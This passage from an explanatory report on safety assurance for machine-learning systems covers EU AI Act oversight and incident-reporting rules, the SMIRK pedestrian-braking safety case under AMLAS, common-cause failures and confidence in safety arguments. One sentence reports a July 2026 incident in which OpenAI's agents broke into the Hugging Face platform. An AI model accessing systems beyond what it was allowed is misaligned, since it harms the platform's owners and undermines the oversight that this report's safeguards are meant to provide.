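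A company can also monitor the wrong thing. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that investigators of major accidents at industrial plants in Grangemouth in 2000 and Texas City in 2005 found that operators had confused process safety with personal safety. A plant can have few slips and falls while the risk of an explosion grows. A robotaxi company that counted only collisions would have missed the ambulance that a stationary Waymo delayed by 40 minutes. Outsiders cannot always check what a company monitors. Robotaxi companies, for example, have refused to disclose how often people assist their cars.

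### Oversight and incident reporting in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires several of these procedures for "high-risk" systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

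| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Staff training in AI, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Human oversight for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Human oversight for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
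| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Driverless cars are an exception, because the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle legislation. The training duty once required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now requires them to "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing a particular level.

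One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must report serious incidents to the national authority, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. The developer normally has up to 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains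 that if the organisation using the system can't reach the developer within 24 hours, it must report the incident itself. The authority then has seven days to act. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting rules, the Act requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the EU AI Act's monitoring and incident reporting requirements as applicable since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only other parts of the Act. It is unclear how many systems these requirements cover, since the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A developer could therefore argue that it has nothing to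 report yet. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

The exemption also gives developers a reason not to change old systems. A company that redesigns one to remove a hazard may have to meet all the Act's requirements, while a competitor can keep selling new units of an unchanged design.

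Even a fully applicable reporting duty would miss useful warnings. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that it is hard to judge consistently which incidents are serious. Near misses generally fall below the threshold for reporting. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin, nobody was hurt, so a rule based on actual harm would not have required a report.

### The weakest defence, or the only one

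Safety engineers usually rank procedures below changes to the design, because people forget, hurry and sometimes lie. In the Claude Code experiment, few testers refused the dangerous command. Cruise's first report to the US road safety regulator about its 2023 crash did not mention that the taxi had dragged the woman. The company later admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

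Procedures also tend to have several steps, each of which can fail. Suppose an incident leads to a correction only if staff notice it, report it, find the cause and fix it. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the procedure works only 41 percent of the time.

The argument for procedural safeguards is that designers cannot remove a hazard they have not thought of. The National Academies point out that systems on public roads or in hospitals will meet new kinds of vehicle or disease even within their intended conditions. They therefore consider it a requirement to keep repeating the cycle of collecting data, retraining and testing after release. Varshney and Alemzadeh report, for example, that incidents with surgical robots continued despite the robots' safe-fail mechanisms, often through unexpected combinations of faulty instruments, surgeons' actions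 and patients' medical histories. They used 14 years of incident reports to the FDA to study the causes and how surgical teams recovered.

This shows that incident reports can reveal hazards, but it does not show how many injuries the reports prevent. The EU's reporting duty is too new to provide that evidence. The repeated face-classification audit is more informative because it measured the products before and after.

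Procedural safeguards deserve their low ranking when developers already know how to remove a hazard. A hospital that finds its model has learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia should correct the model rather than train doctors to distrust it. But doctors found that rule by reviewing the model, and review is a procedure. Interpretable models, safety margins and fallbacks all need someone to inspect, calibrate or test them, so developers cannot avoid the weakness of procedures by relying on design alone.

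Developers can reduce this weakness by automating the steps that need no judgement. If software detects and reports every incident in the four-step example, the chance of a correction rises from 41 to 64 percent. People still have to find the cause and fix it, and a company under commercial pressure may be slow to do either. UL 4600's indicators help because the company chooses the threshold and the affected claim before any breach, when it has less reason to explain the result away.

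## A complete assurance case: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

SMIRK is a research system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. A Swedish group led by the research institute RISE built it so that anyone could study a complete safety case for a machine-learning component. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code, data and test reports. SMIRK combines several defences, and the published results are detailed enough for readers to check whether those defences help or hinder one another.

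### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) revised it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. At each stage, developers fill in a template drawn in Goal Structuring Notation.

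| Stage | What the developers claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in a stated environment | Hazard analysis of the whole system; descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model capture the intent of those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to build and check the model | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
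| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way, and it meets the requirements on their own test data | Log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that the developers never saw | Independent tests or mathematical proof |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is part of the full system | Tests of the full system; monitoring in use |

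After a failure at one stage, the developers may have to return to an earlier one, for example to collect more data. AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis in stage 1 is correct, because that analysis belongs to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

Stage 2 must turn what people want into measurable requirements. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a car that must obey stop signs needs a detector that finds a sign in 95 percent of video frames within 80 metres, reports a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace these requirements with a minimum of 0.90 on a standard accuracy score. The developers must show that a detector with this score meets all three original requirements, because a detector can have a good combined score and still be weak on one of them.

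For stage 5, Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather the verification data to look for realistic conditions that make the model fail. Their example is a car on an icy road in fog and rain, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. They also require that developers not see these data.

### From two hazards to a set of limits

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the object resembles the training data, and fixed rules check for impossibilities, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If confidence in the detection is still high enough, SMIRK brakes at full force. A human driver remains in charge.

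The team identified two hazards at a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for an object it has mistaken for a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

To keep the safety case manageable, the team chose a narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues count their careful specification and the openness of the design as inherently safe design. Under the stricter definition, inherently safe design must remove a hazard, and a narrow domain removes the hazards of night driving only if something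 keeps the car from driving at night.

Among other requirements, the model must find pedestrians with 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7 percent within 50 metres. The 93 percent figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. A reviewer who accepts all the test results could still ask whether the requirements are strict enough.

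Colleagues from the partner organisations reviewed the requirements in a formal inspection. Each reviewer read the document alone before they met to compare findings. The inspection added two requirements, that SMIRK recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance. The team also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15 and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. Together they have found 25, so about five probably remain.

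### Eight people and five shapes

The team generated all its images in a commercial driving simulator. It took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran each through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, angle and distance. It used five simple shapes to represent unfamiliar objects. Images of the same figure look similar, so the team put all images of a given figure in the same data set.

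| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes; woman in business casual; man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes; man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes; child; male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Testing on new pedestrian figures was a sensible precaution, because a model that had merely memorised three people would do badly on the other five. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in developing the model, led the verification. However, the verification images came from the same scripted scenarios as the training images and were not designed to break the model in the way that Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

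YOLOv5 gives each possible pedestrian a confidence between 0 and 1, and SMIRK ignores anything below 0.448. A higher threshold would cause fewer false detections but more missed pedestrians. The team chose 0.448 using 27,843 images from the development data and says the choice includes a safety margin. However, the false-positive rate it reports at this threshold is 0.1 percent per image, which equals the limit. On the internal test data, YOLOv5 alone produced false positives at four times the limit, so any margin was not enough for new figures and shapes. SMIRK therefore needed its anomaly detector to meet the requirement.

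### Rebuilding the picture

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version squeezes the picture into 1,024 numbers, about 3 percent of the original amount of data. It learned to do this almost entirely from pictures of people, so it should rebuild a person well and a traffic cone badly. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the original pixel values and $\hat{x}_1$ to $\hat{x}_n$ the rebuilt ones, the rebuilding error is

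$$E = \frac{(x_1-\hat{x}_1)^2 + (x_2-\hat{x}_2)^2 + \dots + (x_n-\hat{x}_n)^2}{n}.$$

SMIRK rejects the object if $E$ is above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 per pixel. The team set the threshold so that, in part of the development data, it rejected about as many samples as there were outliers.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone takes up so little of the image that it hardly changed the reconstruction error. The final version uses only the area around the detected object, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. It can recognise shapes but is much less suited to detecting that the car has left its operational design domain. AMLAS requires developers to monitor assumptions such as daylight while the system runs, so a real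 vehicle would need a separate check for them.

The detector also works poorly at close range. In the development data, the errors for nearby people and nearby cylinders overlapped, probably because few training images showed anyone so close. The team considered ignoring the detector within 10, 20 or 30 metres and chose 10. A longer cut-off made the remaining decisions more accurate but left the detector unused more often. The gap probably matters little at normal speeds, because a car approaching a stationary object at more than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) is more than 10 metres away when the four-second warning comes, so the detector has a chance to check the object first. It does matter for a slow car, or when something suddenly enters the car's path.

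Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats the object as an anomaly for the rest of the approach, regardless of later images. The team justified this by the narrow domain, in which only one object appears at a time. The rule prevents SMIRK from later reversing a correct rejection, such as that of a cone, but if SMIRK wrongly rejects a person at the start, the rule can prevent it from braking at all. If SMIRK instead reassessed the object in the next image, a tenth of a second later, a car at 15 m/s would travel only 1.5 metres before the mistake could be corrected.

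### The test results

The table compares YOLOv5 alone with YOLOv5 followed by the anomaly detector. The internal test had 105,588 images within 80 metres, and the independent verification had 158,066.

| Measure | Limit | Internal, alone | Internal, with detector | Verification, alone | Verification, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
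| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% (173) | 0.31% (193) | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five consecutive images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The true-positive rates look too low because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. YOLOv5 detected the pedestrian in about 99.8 percent of the internal test images that contained one.

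Some of the false positives were real people around whom YOLOv5 had drawn a poorly fitting box. The team counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true one was at least half the total area the two boxes cover. If two boxes of 100 pixels share 60, the ratio is $60/140 \approx 0.43$, so the detection counts as a false positive even though braking would be right. With the anomaly detector on, all the remaining false positives within 80 metres were of this kind, because the detector rejected every shape.

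On the internal test, the detector worked almost exactly as the team wanted, removing 431 false positives within 80 metres and losing 20 correct detections. On the verification data, it removed 307 false positives but lost 2,762 correct detections, or nine for every false positive. All the lost detections were within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to stop.

Borg and colleagues conclude from the verification that SMIRK met every requirement, but this is doubtful for the last row of the table. The written requirement is that 99 percent of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 percent to fail, but the test allowed 3 percent. The verification result of 2.3 percent is within the test's limit but does not meet the written requirement.

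### The construction worker

The totals for each figure show where the additional misses came from.

| Figure in the verification data | Missed without the detector | Missed with the detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

YOLOv5 often missed the child, but nearly always at distances beyond 80 metres, where SMIRK is not required to recognise pedestrians. It missed the construction worker least often. The anomaly detector then rejected the worker in 3.8 percent of the images where YOLOv5 had made a correct detection, about 200 times as often as it rejected the woman. The anomaly detector had been trained on images of three adults in ordinary clothes, so the worker's clothing may have raised the reconstruction error.

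The miss rate for the worker exceeds the limit of 7 percent. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, the child accounts for 249 and the woman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. All three pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 92,592 images at that distance, or 30,900, show the worker. That gives the worker a miss rate of about 8.4 percent. The combined rate for all three figures is 3.2 percent, which is within the limit.

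Borg and colleagues checked only one group separately: children, who had the most errors overall. The miss rate for children was 0.81 percent within 50 metres. They also reported results for men, but the only man in the verification data was the construction worker, so readers could not tell from the label that the results were for a worker. SMIRK is supposed to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and its makers expect it to encounter road workers. The results for the worker are therefore a defeater for the verification claim in stage 5. The team could answer it by adding workers to the training data and testing on a different worker, or by raising the rejection threshold and accepting more false positives.

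### A rejection leaves the pedestrian to the driver

When SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects an object, the car does not brake, whereas an image rejected by an X-ray model goes to a radiologist. The detector therefore protects against ghost braking, but it increases the danger to pedestrians whenever it wrongly rejects a person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the acceptable response to an anomaly is to leave the car to the human driver.

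This is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, as the hazard analysis assumes. In a driverless car, nobody would be there to brake after the same rejection. Even with a driver, an emergency brake is most useful when the driver is distracted, as the operator was in the Uber crash in Tempe. SMIRK does much less of the driving than Uber's car did, so its driver has more reason to stay alert, but a safety case that relies on the driver still needs evidence about how often drivers react in time.

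The narrow domain also weakens the reason for the detector. SMIRK's domain has no other traffic, so nothing can hit the car from behind if it brakes without cause (ghost braking). Under the conditions the safety case covers, the detector mainly guards against a hazard that the domain has largely removed, and it makes the more serious hazard worse. Ghost braking would matter much more on real roads, where the detector might be worth using despite this drawback.

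SMIRK's false alarms also involve solid objects, because the radar has already detected something that the car will hit and the camera only has to determine whether it is a person. The team assumes that other systems in the car deal with animals and obstacles. If they do not, a compromise would be to warn the driver or brake gently when the radar clearly detects an object but the anomaly detector rejects it.

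### Tests of the whole system

In the final stage, the team tested the complete system in the simulator. Figure, position, speed and direction could be combined in 2,430 ways for pedestrians and 324 for shapes. The team used software to choose 25 pedestrian scenarios and 13 shape scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car, would occur at least once. The team then repeated each scenario with random changes of up to 10 percent.

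SMIRK passed every test. It never braked for a shape, and it started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, which count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. In one, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had barely slowed when it hit her. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before the impact.

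These tests show that the parts work together and are fast enough. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed. The tests provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were random samples of real approaches, 50 successes would only rule out failure rates above about 6 percent. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, or eight runs counting repeats. If SMIRK failed to brake for the worker on one approach in ten, it would still have a 43 percent chance of passing all eight.

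### A safety case for a simulator

AMLAS requires developers who test in a simulator to show that the simulator represents the environment where the system will be used. SMIRK meets this condition easily because its makers intend it only for the simulator and warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Extending the argument to a real car would require new evidence. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over, but the data and deployment stages to change the most.

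The SMIRK team acknowledges that its simulated scenes contain only what someone has added, so the data include no road signs, dogs or shadows that look like people. To teach YOLOv5 what is not a pedestrian, the team used empty scenes and cylinders, which made up less than 2 percent of the development images. Without the cylinders, the model could not distinguish people from simple shapes. The team says it is still an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data. The detector's perfect record against cubes and pyramids is therefore weak evidence that it would not mistake a mailbox or a deer for a pedestrian.

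The radar was also simplified, with every pedestrian given the same radar signature and every shape given the signature of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. In earlier work, some of them had found that nearly identical scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.

The safety case also covers only the component that recognises pedestrians. Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) assume in *SMIRK* that the surrounding development work met ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard. They give no assurance for outside tools, although YOLOv5 and the autoencoder both rely on open-source software from other developers. They also exclude deliberate attacks from the argument.

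Borg and colleagues claim to show how to provide enough evidence that the learned component is safe within its domain. The results for the construction worker give reason to doubt this, even in the simulator. Their more general claim, that even a very narrow domain leads to a large safety case, is well supported. AMLAS calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items, and SMIRK needed all of them for one pedestrian on an empty road. Readers can find the problem with the construction worker only because the team published its results for each figure with and without the detector.

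### Reuse and later changes to AMLAS

Borg and colleagues believed theirs was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. Paterson and colleagues welcome it as impartial evidence of the method's benefits and limitations. The data are still available from AI Sweden, a national AI centre, which also hosts another dataset called MoreSMIRK. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which studies newer systems that combine vision and language with driving decisions, lists SMIRK among existing safety cases for learned driving components.

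AMLAS has also been applied in other fields, including sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. Like the SMIRK case, the wildfire case treats both missed detections and false alarms as hazards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn from rewards, which were not the main focus of the original guidance.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on the period before release. AMLAS supports monitoring after release but does not fully deal with models that keep learning in use, and developers have few tools to automate the work. The 2025 version of AMLAS partly addresses the criticism about monitoring. Developers must now record the assumptions a deployment depends on, such as the hardware and the kinds of input the model will receive, and explain how they will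 detect and handle violations. Paterson and colleagues still regard designing such monitoring, choosing precise safety metrics and justifying data requirements as open problems.

They also want developers to watch for signs that the original hazard analysis was incomplete. For example, after a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer came into clinical use, it turned out that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the map it showed to doctors. Nobody had listed this as a hazard during the design, and an accuracy test would have counted the classification as a success. The team then went back to the hazard analysis that stage 1 depends on.

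## How much confidence a combined safety argument earns

SMIRK's anomaly detector removed false alarms but made the system miss more pedestrians, so adding a defence does not always make a system safer. Even when every defence helps, the benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail in the same situations.

### Misses that defences share

Suppose a car brakes if either of two detectors finds a pedestrian, and each detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 cases. But if half of each detector's misses come from conditions that make both detectors fail, such as dark clothing at night, both miss the same pedestrian in about 1 of 200 cases, which is fifty times as often.

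If $p$ is the miss rate of each detector and $\beta$ is the share of misses with a common cause, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2.$$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | – |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 times |

Adding a third detector with the same weakness would hardly change the last figure.

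Developers need far less data to disprove that two detectors fail independently than to confirm it. Suppose they show both detectors 2,000 pedestrians and each misses 20. If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.2, so ten would disprove independence. If there are none, the second detector could still miss up to 14 percent of the pedestrians that the first one misses, at 95 percent confidence. The joint miss rate could then be 0.14 percent, 14 times the rate for independent detectors. To show directly that the joint miss rate is below 0.01 percent, developers would need about 30,000 pedestrians without a joint miss.

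Machine learning creates many common causes of failure. Two networks trained on the same images can both fail on whatever those images leave out, even if their designs differ.

Several defences may also rely on one uncertainty score. Suppose a car uses the disagreement among four networks to set its safety margin and to decide whether to reject a prediction or ask a remote assistant for help. The developers might count these as three defences in their safety case. But if all four networks mistake an overturned lorry for open road, their disagreement is low, so the car keeps a narrow margin, accepts the prediction and doesn't contact the assistant. The developers could instead let a radar reading trigger the fallback, and have the car request help whenever the weather is outside its operational design domain. One wrong score would then no longer disable all three defences, though heavy rain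 might still affect the radar and the cameras together.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to seven methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm, comparing them with seven conditions in which they might fail. If every method failed in the same conditions, using all seven would protect people no better than using one.

### A target or every reasonable measure

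Developers also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can set a target and show that the risk is below it. For an automated vehicle, the target might be to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers do, which engineers call a positive risk balance. Alternatively, developers can show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that they have taken every safety measure whose cost is reasonable for the benefit it brings.

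A convincing safety case needs to show both that the risk meets the target and that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose a factory robot has to recognise when a worker waves it through, and the target is at most one false recognition in 10,000 encounters. One team takes every reasonable measure and reaches 1 in 4,000. It has satisfied ALARP, but the robot is still too dangerous to rely on gestures. Another team meets the target with 1 in 12,000 but leaves out a cheap improvement, a €5,000 camera that would bring the rate to 1 in 30,000.

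It is hard to show that a machine learning system meets a safety target. A robot that is only slightly better than its target will probably fail the long test needed to prove it. A target based on averages can also hide a change in who is harmed. For example, automated cars could cause fewer deaths overall but kill more pedestrians.

To apply ALARP, developers need to know which measures exist and how much each one helps, and often they don't. For instance, nobody has established what share of a network's neurons a test must activate to be thorough enough. Going through each stage of development in turn makes the team less likely to overlook a measure, but it cannot prove that the list is complete. ALARP can still justify a precaution whose benefit nobody can calculate, such as lifeboats on a supposedly unsinkable ship.

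### Evidence about the causes of failure

To meet a target, developers need evidence about the failure rate. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how a failure develops and which evidence is relevant to each step. Suppose the training images contain few people with umbrellas. This leaves the model with a weakness, which Burton calls an insufficiency. When a pedestrian with an umbrella appears, the weakness may produce an error. The error becomes a failure only if later checks, such as a comparison with other sensors, do not correct it.

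Tests of the whole system measure the failure rate directly. Burton considers them insufficient on their own, because failures are unevenly spread across inputs and nobody knows exactly how often each dangerous condition will occur in use. Developers can supplement them with targeted tests of known weaknesses, measurements of how many errors the later checks correct, and evidence that better training data removed a cause of failure.

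With some invented figures, suppose 1 in 1,000 pedestrians carries an umbrella, the model misses 20 percent of them, and later checks correct 90 percent of those errors. The failure rate from this cause is

$$0.001 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.00002,$$

or 1 in 50,000 pedestrians. In a rainier city where 1 in 50 carries an umbrella, it rises to 1 in 2,500. A whole-system test in the drier city would not have predicted this, but the breakdown does.

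The breakdown can mislead if its figures come from different situations. If the later checks correct 90 percent of ordinary errors but only half of those involving umbrellas, the failure rate in the drier city is 1 in 10,000. The calculation also covers only known causes, so developers still need whole-system tests to find others.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Some researchers put a number on the confidence in each claim of an assurance case and calculate the confidence in the whole. A single probability is a poor choice for this, because 50 percent could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning, instead divides confidence into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. If there are $r$ observations in favour of a claim and $s$ against it, the usual formulas are

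$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Four observations on each side give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With no observations, uncertainty is 1.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) combines such opinions across a complete argument. In its example, a system is safe only if its developers have dealt with two hazards, and either of two measures is enough for the second.

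| Evidence or claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on hazard 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Evidence on one measure against hazard 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence on the other measure | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hazard 1 is dealt with | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Hazard 2 is dealt with | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The system is safe | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

For hazard 1, belief falls from 0.90 to 0.82 because each step of reasoning adds doubt. Even if all the evidence were perfect, belief in the system's safety would reach only 0.86. For hazard 2, belief is higher with both measures together than with either alone, because both would have to fail.

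That last result holds only if the evidence on the two measures is independent. If both pieces of evidence come from the same data set, so that the weaker one adds nothing, belief in the system's safety falls to about 0.65 and disbelief doubles to 0.10. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that developers' evidence is often not independent, for example when they calculate several measurements from one data set or model.

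The example shows how the arithmetic works but does not test whether the results are accurate. Testing this would require checking whether claims with a belief of about 0.74 prove true more often than claims with a lower belief. Until researchers do that, the numbers are more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Herd and colleagues also report that few practitioners use such methods, mainly because of the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

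### Updating confidence while a system runs

Confidence should change when a system performs differently in use than in testing. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, developed a way to update it and tried the method on a traffic-cone detector in a driving simulator. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. From these counts, the subjective logic formulas give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then added some uncertainty about the quality of the test data.

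This belief is a detection rate, which is different from confidence in a claim. The formulas give 0.9558 whether the safety case requires the detector to find 90 percent of cones or 99 percent, even though the test results support the first claim almost conclusively and nearly refute the second.

During the simulated drive, a safety performance indicator checks the camera images in groups of ten. An image counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A group with three violations gives a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Adding its seven successes and three failures to the original counts would lower the overall belief by only 0.001.

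Herd and Heinemann wanted a faster response to danger, so their rule adds the new evidence and then shifts belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. If three violations shift a quarter of the belief, belief falls immediately from about 0.95 to 0.72. Later groups without violations gradually raise it again.

The rule worked as intended in the simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because some were partly hidden, belief fell and then recovered slowly. It rose steadily on a drive without violations. A short drive at night provided little evidence, so considerable uncertainty remained.

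The choice of indicator is a bigger problem than the rule. A detector that missed 40 percent of the cones in every image would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would rise. An image without cones also counts as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in the detector. The monitor also needs the true positions of the cones. The simulator supplies them, but a real car would need another sensor, which might miss the same cones.

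### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, and they may look mainly for evidence that it is. Leveson is a prominent critic of safety cases (*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2016), and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems Leveson identifies.

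The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in flight over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

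MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make the system safe. Haddon-Cave's own criticism was the narrower one that people should remember safety cases are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". One accident shows that an expensive safety case can be worthless, but not that systems with safety cases are more dangerous than those without.

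Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject some objections to them, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The main reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic, documented search and describes a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the drone with a supposedly sufficient battery, a second team would try to prove that it will run out of power. That team would have a reason to look for flights in cold weather or with an old battery, which the original team might not have considered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a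 standard record for each defeater, including who reviewed it, how engineers will monitor or reduce the problem, and what risk remains.

*Assurance 2.0* also recommends competent outside reviewers but notes that they usually arrive late in the project. Nor do they guarantee a sound safety case, since the Nimrod's was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ. Gohar and colleagues warn that the search for defeaters can suffer from the same bias as the safety case and become superficial. The reply is therefore convincing only if reviewers have enough time and information to find serious problems, and enough authority to make the developers deal with them.

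### How many flaws reviewers find

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe how two of them independently searched three real safety cases for faulty reasoning and then compared their findings. Planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find would be a more conclusive test of reviewers.

| Subject of the safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Distinct flaws | Found by both |
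|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

They later agreed that one of reviewer A's findings in the waste case was valid reasoning.

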